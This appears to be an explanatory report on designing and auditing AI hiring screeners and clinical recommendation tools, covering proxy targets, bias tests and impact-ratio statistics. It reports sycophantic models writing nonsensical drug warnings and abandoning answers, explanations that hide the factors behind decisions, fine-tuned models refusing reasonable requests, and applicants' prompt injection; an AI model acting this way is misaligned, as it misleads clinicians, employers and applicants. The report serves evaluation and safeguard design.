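# Designing safeguards for AI hiring screeners and medical recommendation systems

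## How hiring screeners and medical recommendation systems work, help and fail

A hiring screener is software that scores, ranks or sorts job applicants before a person decides whom to interview. A medical recommendation system is software that suggests diagnoses, tests or treatments to a clinician for a particular patient. A person usually makes the final decision but often looks closely only at what the software recommends, so a software error can determine the outcome before anyone has studied the case.

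Each of these tools has a provider, which supplies the tool or the AI model inside it, and a deployer, which is the employer, clinic or insurer that uses the tool on people. Several providers may form a chain. For example, HireVue, a large American seller of automated video interviews, builds its product on another company's language model, according to Money Talks News' *It's a 'Paradox'*.

Estimates of how many employers use screeners vary. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) put the share at over 90% of US employers in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) gives a similar figure but qualifies it with "allegedly". In a survey by the hiring-software company Greenhouse, reported in TechRadar's *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'*, 79% of recruiters used AI somewhere in the hiring process.

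### From application to shortlist

The talent platform pymetrics is a well-documented example because Bommasani and colleagues obtained its records. Employers send applicants to the pymetrics site to play 12 or 16 short games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. The software converts the play into numerical features, which it stores and reuses if the same person applies to another pymetrics employer within 330 days.

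A model built for that position then converts the features into a score between 0 and 1. Scores above 0.5 are labelled "recommend" and scores below 0.5 "do not recommend". Recruiters see the label, though some employers prefer a red, yellow or green mark or five tiers. The cut-off discards information, since in the two-label version a score of 0.51 gets the same label as 0.99 but the opposite label to 0.49. Each position drew 2,404 applications on average, too many for people to read. On average the models recommended 58.2% of the applicants for a position, and employers typically rejected the rest.

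Models of this type learn from past cases. For each role, pymetrics uses the game results of at least 50 current employees as examples of what to look for, and random profiles from its database as examples of everyone else. The employer influences the model mainly by choosing those employees, since nobody writes down what a good candidate is. A high score means that the applicant played the games like those employees, which does not necessarily mean that he or she would do the job well.

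A general language model can instead compare résumés with written criteria. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tests this approach with 14 job descriptions from the Indian labour market, each listing required and preferred qualifications. The requirements for a backend software engineer include backend experience, REST APIs, SQL and automated testing. A résumé that meets every requirement should at least reach the shortlist. The experimenters create variants of the résumés by removing a required skill such as SQL or adding a preferred one such as Docker.

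An employer can read written criteria and argue about them before anyone applies, which is hard to do with a model trained on game results. But a language model may apply those criteria less consistently than a pymetrics model, which always returns the same result for the same features. For Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, investigators submitted identical CVs to identical job listings on two commercial platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in early 2026. The scores differed on both platforms, and on Talenteria they varied enough to decide between an interview and a rejection. The test was small, with ten copies of a CV for each of two jobs, but the variation matters because an applicant submits only one copy.

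### From patient visit to alert

A clinic visit follows similar steps. Suppose a parent brings in a child with a cough and a runny nose, and the clinician proposes an antibiotic. The clinician types the symptoms, temperature, examination findings, diagnosis and prescription into the electronic record. The tool uses this note and the child's age, allergies and current medicines to estimate how likely the treatment is to be a mistake.

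If the estimate passes a cut-off, an alert appears. It might suggest leaving out the antibiotic because nothing in the note points to a bacterial infection. The clinician can change the prescription or keep it. If the estimate stays below the cut-off, no alert appears, and a busy clinician may take that as approval.

A medical model, too, may learn from past cases or work from written guidance. A model trained on old records can estimate the chance that a patient will deteriorate, but it learns from what earlier clinicians chose to test for and write down. A general language model can compare a clinician's note with a treatment guideline. AI Consult, which clinicians in Kenya have used in trials, runs on this kind of model.

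People notice different mistakes in the two settings. A false medical alert interrupts the clinician, who can see that it is wrong and may complain. But if a hiring screener leads a recruiter to skip a good application, the recruiter doesn't see the mistake and so can't report it.

### Two invented systems and their benefit

Two invented systems make the benefit of such tools easy to count.

The example screener serves an employer with 2,400 applicants, of whom 400 are qualified. Recruiters have time to read 600 applications. The screener picks 600, of which 300 come from qualified people. A random 600 would include 100 from qualified people on average, because one in six applicants is qualified. With the screener, recruiters therefore read applications from 200 more qualified people.

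The example clinic tool covers 1,000 visits a day, of which 100 contain a treatment error. The tool flags 60 of those 100 visits and 45 of the other 900. Clinicians act on 70% of the correct flags, so the tool prevents 0.7 × 60 = 42 errors a day.

| Invented system | Cases | Selected or flagged | Not selected or flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example screener | Qualified applicants | 300 | 100 | 400 |
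| Example screener | Other applicants | 300 | 1,700 | 2,000 |
| Example clinic tool | Visits with a treatment error | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Example clinic tool | Visits without one | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Neither tool is especially accurate. Half of the people on the screener's shortlist are unqualified, and it leaves the applications of 100 qualified people unread. In the clinic, 58 errors a day still reach patients, 40 because the tool misses them and 18 because the clinician does not act on the flag. The screener's benefit of 200 also assumes that recruiters would otherwise read applications at random. If they could find 150 qualified people by skimming, the benefit would be 150.

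### What it costs to remove the tool or block every doubtful case

In these examples, removing the faulty tool means 200 fewer qualified applicants read in each hiring round and 42 more treatment errors a day, even though removal looks cautious. The employer could read every application instead, but that would take four times as long. Some employers receive far too many applications to do this. Goldman Sachs had 360,000 applicants for 2,600 internships in 2025, or about 138 for each place, Money Talks News reports. Companies now receive nearly three times as many applications for entry-level jobs as in 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026).

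Employers that keep the tool but reject anything suspicious can turn away real applicants. The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026) reports that almost 90% of the 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in the Greenhouse survey acknowledged they had probably rejected real applications because they believed AI had generated them. Greenhouse promotes AI interviews as the remedy, so it has an interest in the finding. The figure is a share of recruiters and hiring managers, not of applications, so it doesn't show how many good candidates they lost.

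Suppose an employer using the invented screener applies such a rule and discards one in five of the 600 shortlisted applications as suspicious, and that qualified and unqualified applicants are equally likely to be discarded. The shortlist then loses 60 of its 300 qualified people, and the benefit falls from 200 to 140. The retained benefit, meaning the benefit with a safeguard divided by the benefit without it, is 140 / 200 = 0.7. Filling the 120 empty places at random from the 1,800 people who were not shortlisted would recover only about seven qualified applicants, because only 100 of the 1,800 are qualified.

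In the clinic, the equivalent rule would hold every flagged treatment until a second clinician had checked it. If the second check were always right, the clinic would prevent all 60 flagged errors instead of 42. It would also delay 45 sound treatments a day, or two and a half for each of the 18 additional errors prevented. Those delays may be justified for a dangerous drug but not for a cough medicine.

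### What field trials show about AI in hiring

The best field evidence that AI can help hiring comes from interviews. For *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits entry-level customer-service staff in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025 they randomised 67,056 eligible applications, assigning 40,103 to an AI voice interviewer and 13,557 to a human recruiter, and letting the remaining applicants choose.

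The experiment varied whether the voice agent or a human recruiter interviewed applicants, using the same interview guide. In both cases, applicants then took a language and analytical test, and a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test before deciding whether to make an offer.

| Share of all applicants in the group | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 9.73% | 8.70% |
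| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% |
| Still employed after one month | 5.42% | 4.62% |

In relative terms these are gains of 12%, 18% and 17%. For every 1,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to about ten more offers and eight more people in work a month later. Only 13% of the firm's own recruiters had predicted higher retention, while 48% had predicted lower. One possible reason for the result, based on the transcripts, is that the voice agent covered an average of 6.8 of the guide's 14 topics, against 5.5 for human interviewers, which gave the recruiter who made the decision more information.

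Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that AI-interviewed people who started the job were 6% more likely to stay for 30 days, but that figure applies to everyone who accepted an offer, including some who never started. Among those who did start, about 82% stayed in both groups, based on the working paper's counts of 2,172 of 2,653 in the AI group and 626 of 763 in the human group. The AI interviews therefore led to more hires who turned up, and those hires stayed about as long as the others. That is still a good result for the firm, since hiring more people could easily have meant hiring worse ones. The revised *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) also reports no decline in the productivity of those hired.

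Other employers may gain less. PSG offers a job to every applicant who meets its standard because its clients always need staff, whereas an employer with ten vacancies cannot make 12% more offers. About 7% of the AI interviews had technical problems, and in 5% the applicant refused to talk to a machine. Recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm.

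Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, ran two more experiments at micro1, a recruitment platform where two of the four authors work. In the first, 1,108 candidates for technical jobs completed an AI interview. Recruiters saw the interview report for a randomly chosen group of candidates, and only the résumé and a résumé score for the rest. A hiring manager then interviewed the shortlisted candidates without knowing which group they came from. Of those shortlisted using the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it. The data are consistent with a gain of anywhere from about 1 to 34 percentage points. The second experiment used the AI interview in a live hiring process with 34,493 applicants and found a gain of 20 percentage points, but the data are also consistent with no gain.

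About three in four applicants whom micro1 invited never completed the 30- to 40-minute interview. Aka and colleagues also cite a trial in which requiring an AI-evaluated interview cut the share of people continuing their application by about 53%, with the strongest effect among women and the most qualified applicants. An employer that counts only the people who reach the final round will miss those who dropped out.

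None of these trials tested a résumé screener. An interviewer collects new information about a person, while a screener sorts what applicants have already sent in and removes most of them from consideration, so gains from interviewers are weak evidence for screeners. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* describes a more relevant field experiment by Cowgill. A large company trained an algorithm to predict which software engineers would pass its interviews, then let it overrule experienced human screeners in randomly chosen cases. According to a summary by Aka and colleagues, the algorithm selected better candidates than the human screeners did and gave more interviews to people with unusual backgrounds. However, it was trained to predict only interview success, and the experiment predates today's language models.

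### Three failures and three kinds of safeguard

A tool can show an average benefit in a trial and still do harm that doesn't appear in the average. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, coded 40 works on recruitment AI and found none that tested usefulness, fairness, privacy and security together. Three ways these systems go wrong are worth separating because each calls for different protection.

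**Alignment failure** means that the system does the task its makers built or trained it for well, but that task is not what its users need. In Privacy International's tests, both platforms scored generic CVs from ChatGPT above human-written ones, although the generic CVs named no employers or universities. American health systems chose patients for extra care using software that predicted future cost as a stand-in for illness. The software ranked Black patients below white patients who were no sicker.

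**Deliberate misuse** is using or manipulating a system for a purpose it should not serve. TechRadar reports that some job applicants add text aimed at the screening software. When a model treats such text as an instruction rather than as material to assess, this is called prompt injection. In medicine, Practice Fusion, an American maker of health-record software, took payments from an opioid company in return for alerts that encouraged doctors to prescribe opioids.

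**Single-provider dependence** means that many decisions rely on one provider, so its errors, outages and choices affect all of them. Among people who applied to ten positions through pymetrics, 4% received a "do not recommend" for all ten. Bommasani and colleagues found that this was more than chance would produce. If a hundred clinics take drug advice from one model, a bad update can give all their clinicians the same wrong advice at once.

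The safeguards also fall into three kinds:

- Technical safeguards are protections inside the software, such as a filter that strips hidden text from a résumé before the model reads it.
- Policy safeguards are rules and contract terms, such as a clause that obliges a provider to warn clinics before it changes its model.
- Social safeguards are people who can notice and contest errors, such as a recruiter who reads a sample of the rejected applications.

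One protection often needs all three kinds of safeguard. A right to have a person review a rejection is a policy safeguard, but it does little for the applicant unless the software recorded why it rejected the application and a recruiter has the time and authority to reverse the result.

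## Choosing what the system predicts and testing it before use

An employer wants to hire people who will do a job well, and a health system wants to find the patients who most need care. Records do not show either directly, so developers train the software to predict a stand-in that they can measure. This stand-in, called the target, might be an applicant's resemblance to current staff or past spending on a patient's care.

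Alignment failure often starts with the choice of what the system predicts, as it can with the pymetrics models. If the target is wrong, improving the model's accuracy doesn't help, because the model only gets better at predicting the wrong thing.

### Two equally ill patients

Suppose two patients both have diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and heart failure. Patient A lives near a clinic, goes to every check-up and costs the insurer $9,000 a year. Patient B lives two bus rides away, can't easily take time off work and costs $7,200. The health system offers a dedicated nurse to anyone whose predicted cost for next year is above $8,000.

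A model that predicts both patients' costs with no error still enrols patient A and leaves out patient B. The difficulty that kept patient B away from care also keeps them out of the programme. If the model counts chronic conditions instead, both patients have four and get the same decision.

### An algorithm that predicted spending instead of illness

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found this problem in the American software that ranked patients by predicted cost for care programmes offering dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the study in their university course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

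The researchers had the software's inputs, target and scores, which companies rarely share. They could compare these with patients' later health. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The software used one year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict total medical spending in the next year. It did not use race. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered whether to enrol those between the 55th and 97th.

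The score predicted spending about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that Black patients were in worse health.

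The two results are consistent because Black patients had $1,801 less in medical spending a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample was insured, so lack of insurance can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including difficulty with transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system and discrimination by clinicians, but they did not measure how much each contributed.

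The researchers estimated the effect on enrolment by simulating the replacement of healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three new models in the same way to predict different targets, using two-thirds of the data, and tested them on the rest. "Avoidable spending" in the table means spending on emergency visits and hospital stays.

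| Target of the new model | Share of all spending in its top 3% of patients | Share of avoidable spending | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total spending to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. Whether the change makes the programme more or less beneficial depends on what the health system wants to achieve. In relative terms, the share of total spending that the programme reaches fell by 27% (from 16.5% to 12.1%), the share of avoidable spending fell by 3%, and the share of chronic illness rose by 41%.

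The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the inputs and training method but replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The result is good evidence that a new target can remove most of the bias in the scores, though the researchers did not track whether patients' health improved.

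Doctors' involvement did little to correct the original score. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity test as a reliable measure. Reviewers also need to ask whether a model's target is a suitable stand-in for patients' needs, and *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes that question for this reason. Even a count of chronic conditions can mislead, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

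### Hiring bias that appears in realistic conditions

When a general language model screens résumés, the employer supplies the target as written criteria. The model's training also affects how it applies them, so it may respond to details outside the criteria. A matched-pair test can reveal this by comparing the model's decisions on two versions of an application that differ only in a detail that should not matter, such as the name.

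In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran such tests on models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller open-weight models. They used real résumés for IT jobs and changed the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias.

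With a short, simple prompt, the instructions worked, and the four open models showed racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points in interview rates. The researchers then added the company's name, the job location and text from Meta's public careers page. The gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. When biases appeared, they favoured Black over white applicants and women over men. Removing the diversity-related phrases from Meta's text made little difference.

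Asking the models to explain their reasoning before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The explanations did not reveal the cause. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, and none of its explanations mentioned either. An employer that checked for bias by reading the explanations would have missed it.

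Removing names would not fully solve the problem. Karvonen and Marks added an alumni group from either a historically Black college or a mainly white university to anonymous résumés, and the models' decisions again differed depending on the college. A college can signal things other than race, but an edit designed to remove racial information reduced this gap too.

That edit changes the numbers that a model computes internally while it reads. The researchers ran the open models on invented scenarios and averaged these numbers separately for each group. The difference between the averages gives a direction, *u*, along which the model represents race or gender. They then moved every new internal state, *v*, to the midpoint between the groups along that direction, *b*:

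*v′ = v − (v·u − b)u*

Here *v·u* is the state's position along the direction. If Black-sounding names average 4 on this scale and white-sounding names average 2, the edit sets both to 3 and leaves the other components unchanged. The researchers applied this edit to each word or word fragment at every layer of the model.

The edit reduced every gap to less than 2.5 points, and most to less than 1 point. To check for side effects, the researchers measured what share of candidates the open models accepted and how the models scored on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam.

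| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before, realistic prompt | Accepted after, realistic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The edit lowered exam scores only slightly for three of the models, but it also raised Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate by 13.5 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias, which seems insufficient here. Closing an 11-point gap by raising the lower group's acceptance rate to match the higher group's would raise the average by only 5.5 points, so the edit probably also made this model more lenient. The edit also requires access to a model's internal numbers, so an employer that rents a closed model would need the provider to apply it.

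In a larger study that includes newer models, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026, each on 24,024 pairs of applicant profiles with different names. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest, favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. The models from 2024 onwards showed either no clear racial gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black-sounding names. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender.

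These results support Karvonen and Marks's finding on the direction of bias, but they do not show that newer models are safe in realistic conditions. Gao and colleagues used a short prompt without company-culture text or a top-10% rule, and the 2025 models had also looked fair with a simple prompt. The direction of bias may also depend on the job advert. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions (2026)* describes widespread scoring in favour of women, but also cites a study in which ChatGPT reproduced gendered wording from job descriptions. An employer therefore needs to test its own model with its own prompt and adverts.

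### Medical models that agree with a mistaken user

Many developers train language models on human ratings of the models' answers, which can reward agreement as well as accuracy. This can lead to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. In a clinic, a sycophantic tool could approve a mistaken prescription because the clinician sounds sure of it.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, tested this with 50 drugs that have both a brand name and a generic name. They asked models to write a letter warning people about new side effects of the brand-name drug and advising them to take the generic instead. The request makes no sense, because both names refer to the same drug. The researchers' earlier work had shown that the models could match the names almost perfectly.

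GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, in versions from June 2023 to July 2024, wrote the letter in all 50 cases. Llama3-8B wrote it in 47. Llama3-70B refused most often, but in only 21 cases.

Telling the model in the prompt that it could refuse helped, as did telling it to first recall the relationship between the drug names. With both instructions, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused and gave the correct reason in 47 of 50 cases. GPT-4o-mini refused 31 requests and Llama3-70B refused 46. Llama3-8B also refused more often, but in 33 cases it did not explain the error. The recall instruction has limited practical use because someone must know in advance which fact matters.

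The researchers also fine-tuned (further trained) the two smallest models on 300 examples of good refusals, then tested them on 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training examples. GPT-4o-mini's refusals rose from 12 to 100 and Llama3-8B's from 30 to 99, but GPT-4o-mini gave the correct explanation in only 79 cases and Llama3-8B in 70.

Fine-tuning barely changed the models' scores on ten general and medical benchmarks. However, when Chen and colleagues gave the fine-tuned models 20 reasonable requests, including some based on real drug recalls, GPT-4o-mini complied with only 15 and Llama3-8B with 12. These results cast doubt on their conclusion that the models did not become too cautious, though 20 requests are too few for a precise estimate. GPT-4o-mini's true compliance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nine in ten.

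Work from 2026 suggests the problem persists, although the tasks differ from the drug-name test. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) cites two studies in which many models abandoned their answers in medical conversations the first time a user objected. It also cites a study in which fabricated sources made models more likely to agree with a user when the sources came with the question, but less likely when they came after the model had answered. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* compares ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on 67 cases of unruptured brain aneurysm. Changes in the patient's perspective and emotional tone affected the three models differently, and no version of the prompt consistently brought their advice closer to the experts' consensus.

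### A procedure for testing before use

The employer or clinic should write down the outcome it wants before anyone chooses the data. The outcome should be specific enough to test, such as "meets the job's written standards after six months" rather than "good employee." The employer or clinic can then list the available measures that could stand in for that outcome and ask whom each would misjudge.

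| Intended outcome | Possible stand-in | People whom it may misjudge |
|---|---|---|
| Does the job well | Resemblance to current staff | Capable applicants unlike those hired before |
| Does the job well | Success in past interviews | Applicants of a kind that interviewers underrated |
| Needs extra care | Past spending | Ill patients who could not reach care |
| Needs extra care | Number of diagnoses | Ill patients whom no doctor has examined |
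| Treatment is a mistake | A clinician later changed it | Patients whose clinician never noticed the mistake |

Developers can use old records to check how much the choice of target matters. If two proxies select different people, developers should look at those people before choosing a target. They should also compare the model's scores with an outcome it was not trained to predict, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they compared predicted spending with health.

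The next step is to test the tool on matched pairs, which are cases that differ only in a detail that should not affect the result. These tests use the same prompt, job advert, company text and cut-off that the tool will use in service. For a hiring screener, the pairs can differ in name, pronouns or college. For a medical tool, a clinician must decide which details are irrelevant, since age and sex often affect treatment. A test for sycophancy can present the same case with and without a wrong suggestion from the user. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* uses this design and counts how many correct diagnoses become incorrect after a misleading cue.

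Some decisions will differ by chance. McNemar's test shows whether the changes favour one group more than chance would explain. Suppose an employer tests 1,000 pairs and the screener makes the same decision in 945. In 40 of the other pairs it rejects only the version with a name from group B, and in 15 it accepts only that version. If the name had no systematic effect, each of the 55 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and about 27.5 would go against group B. The test statistic is:

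(40 − 15)² / (40 + 15) = 625 / 55 = 11.4

If there were no bias, a value above 3.84 would occur only about 5% of the time, and a value as high as 11.4 less than 0.1% of the time. Gao and colleagues use a more cautious version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring, which gives 10.5. Either way, the employer has strong evidence of bias. The bias is 25 / 1,000, or 2.5 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 1 to 4 points.

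A test with too few pairs can be inconclusive. With 100 pairs, an employer might see four changes against the group and one in its favour. The statistic would be only 1.8, which neither confirms nor rules out bias. An employer that tests many different details should also require stronger evidence for each, because some will appear to matter by chance.

The total number of changed decisions also matters. If 200 decisions went against a group and 200 went in its favour, McNemar's statistic would be zero even though changing the name altered 400 decisions. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B made different decisions in 3,643 of the 24,024 pairs, or 15%, while the average gap was only 3 points. They used a setting that makes a model's answers repeatable, but some commercial screeners give different scores to identical CVs. An employer should therefore also submit identical pairs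 to see how many decisions change when the name stays the same.

A matched-pair test can't show that a system predicts the right thing. The spending algorithm did not use race, so changing only a patient's recorded race would not have changed any scores. Kusner and Loftus warn that few aspects of discrimination are as easy to test as a name, and that such experiments can underestimate the effects of discrimination. Ratios of different groups' selection rates in live use can reveal some of what these tests miss.

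If the target is wrong, the developers should replace it and retrain the model. If a language model responds to irrelevant details, they can revise the criteria and prompt, fine-tune the model or edit its internal representations. Instructions against bias are easy to add, but Karvonen and Marks show that such instructions may stop working when the rest of the prompt changes. After any repair, the developers need to repeat the matched-pair test on new cases and test the model's accuracy.

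Suppose the repair reduces the example screener's accuracy by about 5%, the share of its original exam score that Gemma-3 12B lost. If the number of qualified people on the shortlist falls by the same proportion, from 300 to 285, the benefit falls from 200 to 185, and the retained benefit is about 0.92. With Mistral Small's much smaller loss, the retained benefit would be above 0.99. A general-knowledge exam is only a rough guide to performance in hiring, so the employer should measure the loss on its own past applications.

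The example clinic tool could lose more. Suppose fine-tuning makes it withhold one in four correct alerts, the same proportion of reasonable requests that GPT-4o-mini refused. Correct alerts would fall from 60 to 45 a day and errors averted from 42 to 31.5, a retained benefit of 0.75. At Llama3-8B's refusal rate, the retained benefit would be 0.6. A general benchmark might not detect either loss, so the clinic should retest the tool on past visits where an alert was needed, as well as on visits where the clinician's suggestion was wrong.

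## Measuring errors for each job and each patient group

A developer or employer chooses the cases used to test a tool before launch, and the real applicants and patients it later handles may differ from those cases. After launch, the employer or clinic can count the tool's decisions and errors. However, a single total can look acceptable even when the tool fails for one job or one group of patients.

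### The impact ratio and the z-test

In hiring, the usual starting point is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, uses a threshold of 0.8, often called the four-fifths rule. A ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate, but it does not by itself prove that an employer broke the law.

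A low ratio can also occur by chance, especially when few people apply. The pooled two-proportion z-test compares the gap between two groups with the gap that chance would usually produce:

*z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]*

Here *s₁* and *s₂* are the two groups' selection rates, *n₁* and *n₂* are their numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate for both groups combined. If the tool were equally likely to recommend people from either group, *z* would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time. Bommasani and colleagues say that a position shows "adverse impact" if the ratio is below 0.8 and *z* is outside this range.

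Each condition covers a weakness in the other. If ten people from each group apply and the tool recommends three from one group and five from the other, the ratio is 0.6, but *z* is only −0.9, so the gap could easily be chance. If 10,000 people from each group apply and the tool recommends 48% of one group and 50% of the other, *z* is −2.8 and the ratio is 0.96, so the gap is probably real but small.

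The result also depends on which applications the employer counts together. Stanford HAI illustrates this with a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rejects them for finance jobs. The table gives invented figures for a similar case with two groups, B and W.

| Jobs | Group B recommended | Group W recommended | Impact ratio | *z* for the less selected group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
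| Warehouse | 280 of 400 (70%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 0.71, against W | −5.8 |
| Finance | 120 of 400 (30%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 0.60, against B | −5.8 |
| Both together | 400 of 800 (50%) | 400 of 800 (50%) | 1.0 | 0 |

For finance, the two groups together have a selection rate of 320 / 800 = 0.4, so the calculation is:

*z* = (0.30 − 0.50) / √[0.4 × 0.6 × (1/400 + 1/400)] = −0.20 / 0.0346 = −5.8

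A gap this large would almost never occur by chance. Yet the pooled figures show no gap, because the tool's bias toward group B in warehouse jobs cancels out its bias toward group W in finance. Applicants from group B are still at a disadvantage when they apply for finance jobs.

Testing each job separately requires enough applicants for each one. If the tool recommends 50% of one group and 40% of the other, the ratio is 0.8, and each group needs about 190 applicants before *z* reaches 1.96. With 30 applicants in each group, the test would detect only a much larger gap, such as 50% against 25%. An employer with few applicants can combine several hiring rounds for the same job if the model and cut-off stay the same.

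### Adverse impact in the pymetrics data

The records that Bommasani and colleagues obtained from pymetrics show this problem on a large scale. They cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The employers come from 11 industries, including finance, manufacturing and warehousing. Because the researchers had the tool's recommendations, they did not need to send fictitious applications.

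In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) says that it removes bias from each algorithm before launch and checks the results frequently afterwards. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes the test before launch. The company runs each new model on a separate set of players, typically more than 10,000, with equal numbers from each group that US regulators track. It searches for the combination of game features that predicts best with the least bias. If no model meets its standards, including the four-fifths rule, it launches none.

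Wilson and colleagues inspected the source code and data and found that the software did carry out this test. The audit was only partly independent, because pymetrics paid for it and four of the paper's eight authors worked there. It also did not cover the company's checks after launch.

Researchers from pymetrics had also studied live results and found no differences between groups that would prompt scrutiny under US guidance. Bommasani and colleagues found the same when they pooled all the applications. The models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio between a group's rate and the highest rate is 52.5 / 58.3 = 0.90, well above the guidance's threshold of 0.8.

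The picture changed when the researchers tested each position separately. They included only positions with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race.

| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
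| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

Bommasani and colleagues ran hundreds of tests, some of which could flag a position by chance. They therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions to 5%. The method starts with each position's p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed.

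Suppose an employer tests ten positions. The five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.030 and 0.045, and the rest are above 0.05. Without a correction, all five count as significant. The correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.005, the next with 0.010, the next with 0.015 and so on up to 0.050. It then finds the largest p-value at or below its limit and flags that position and every position with a smaller one. Here 0.012 is below 0.015, but 0.030 is above 0.020 and 0.045 is above 0.025, so the correction flags three positions instead of five.

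The uncorrected figures still matter. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a regulator may investigate one employer over one position, and that the employer can't dismiss a gap there just because pymetrics serves hundreds of other positions.

The 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants received 39,986 applications from them, or 25.9% of all applications by Black applicants, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of these positions. Stanford HAI's summary mistakenly gives the 26% as a share of applicants. For Asian applicants, the positions with adverse impact received 14.7% of applications, and 18.5% of applicants applied to at least one. If the models had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most selected group in each affected position, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have advanced.

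Even averaging within an occupation hid most of the adverse impact. In computer and mathematical jobs, the average impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, but eight of the 48 positions showed adverse impact after the correction. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group in which the average fell below 0.8, for both Black and Asian applicants. The official worked example for New York City's law on hiring audits appears to combine different positions and even different employers, so an audit that follows it could miss adverse impact in individual positions.

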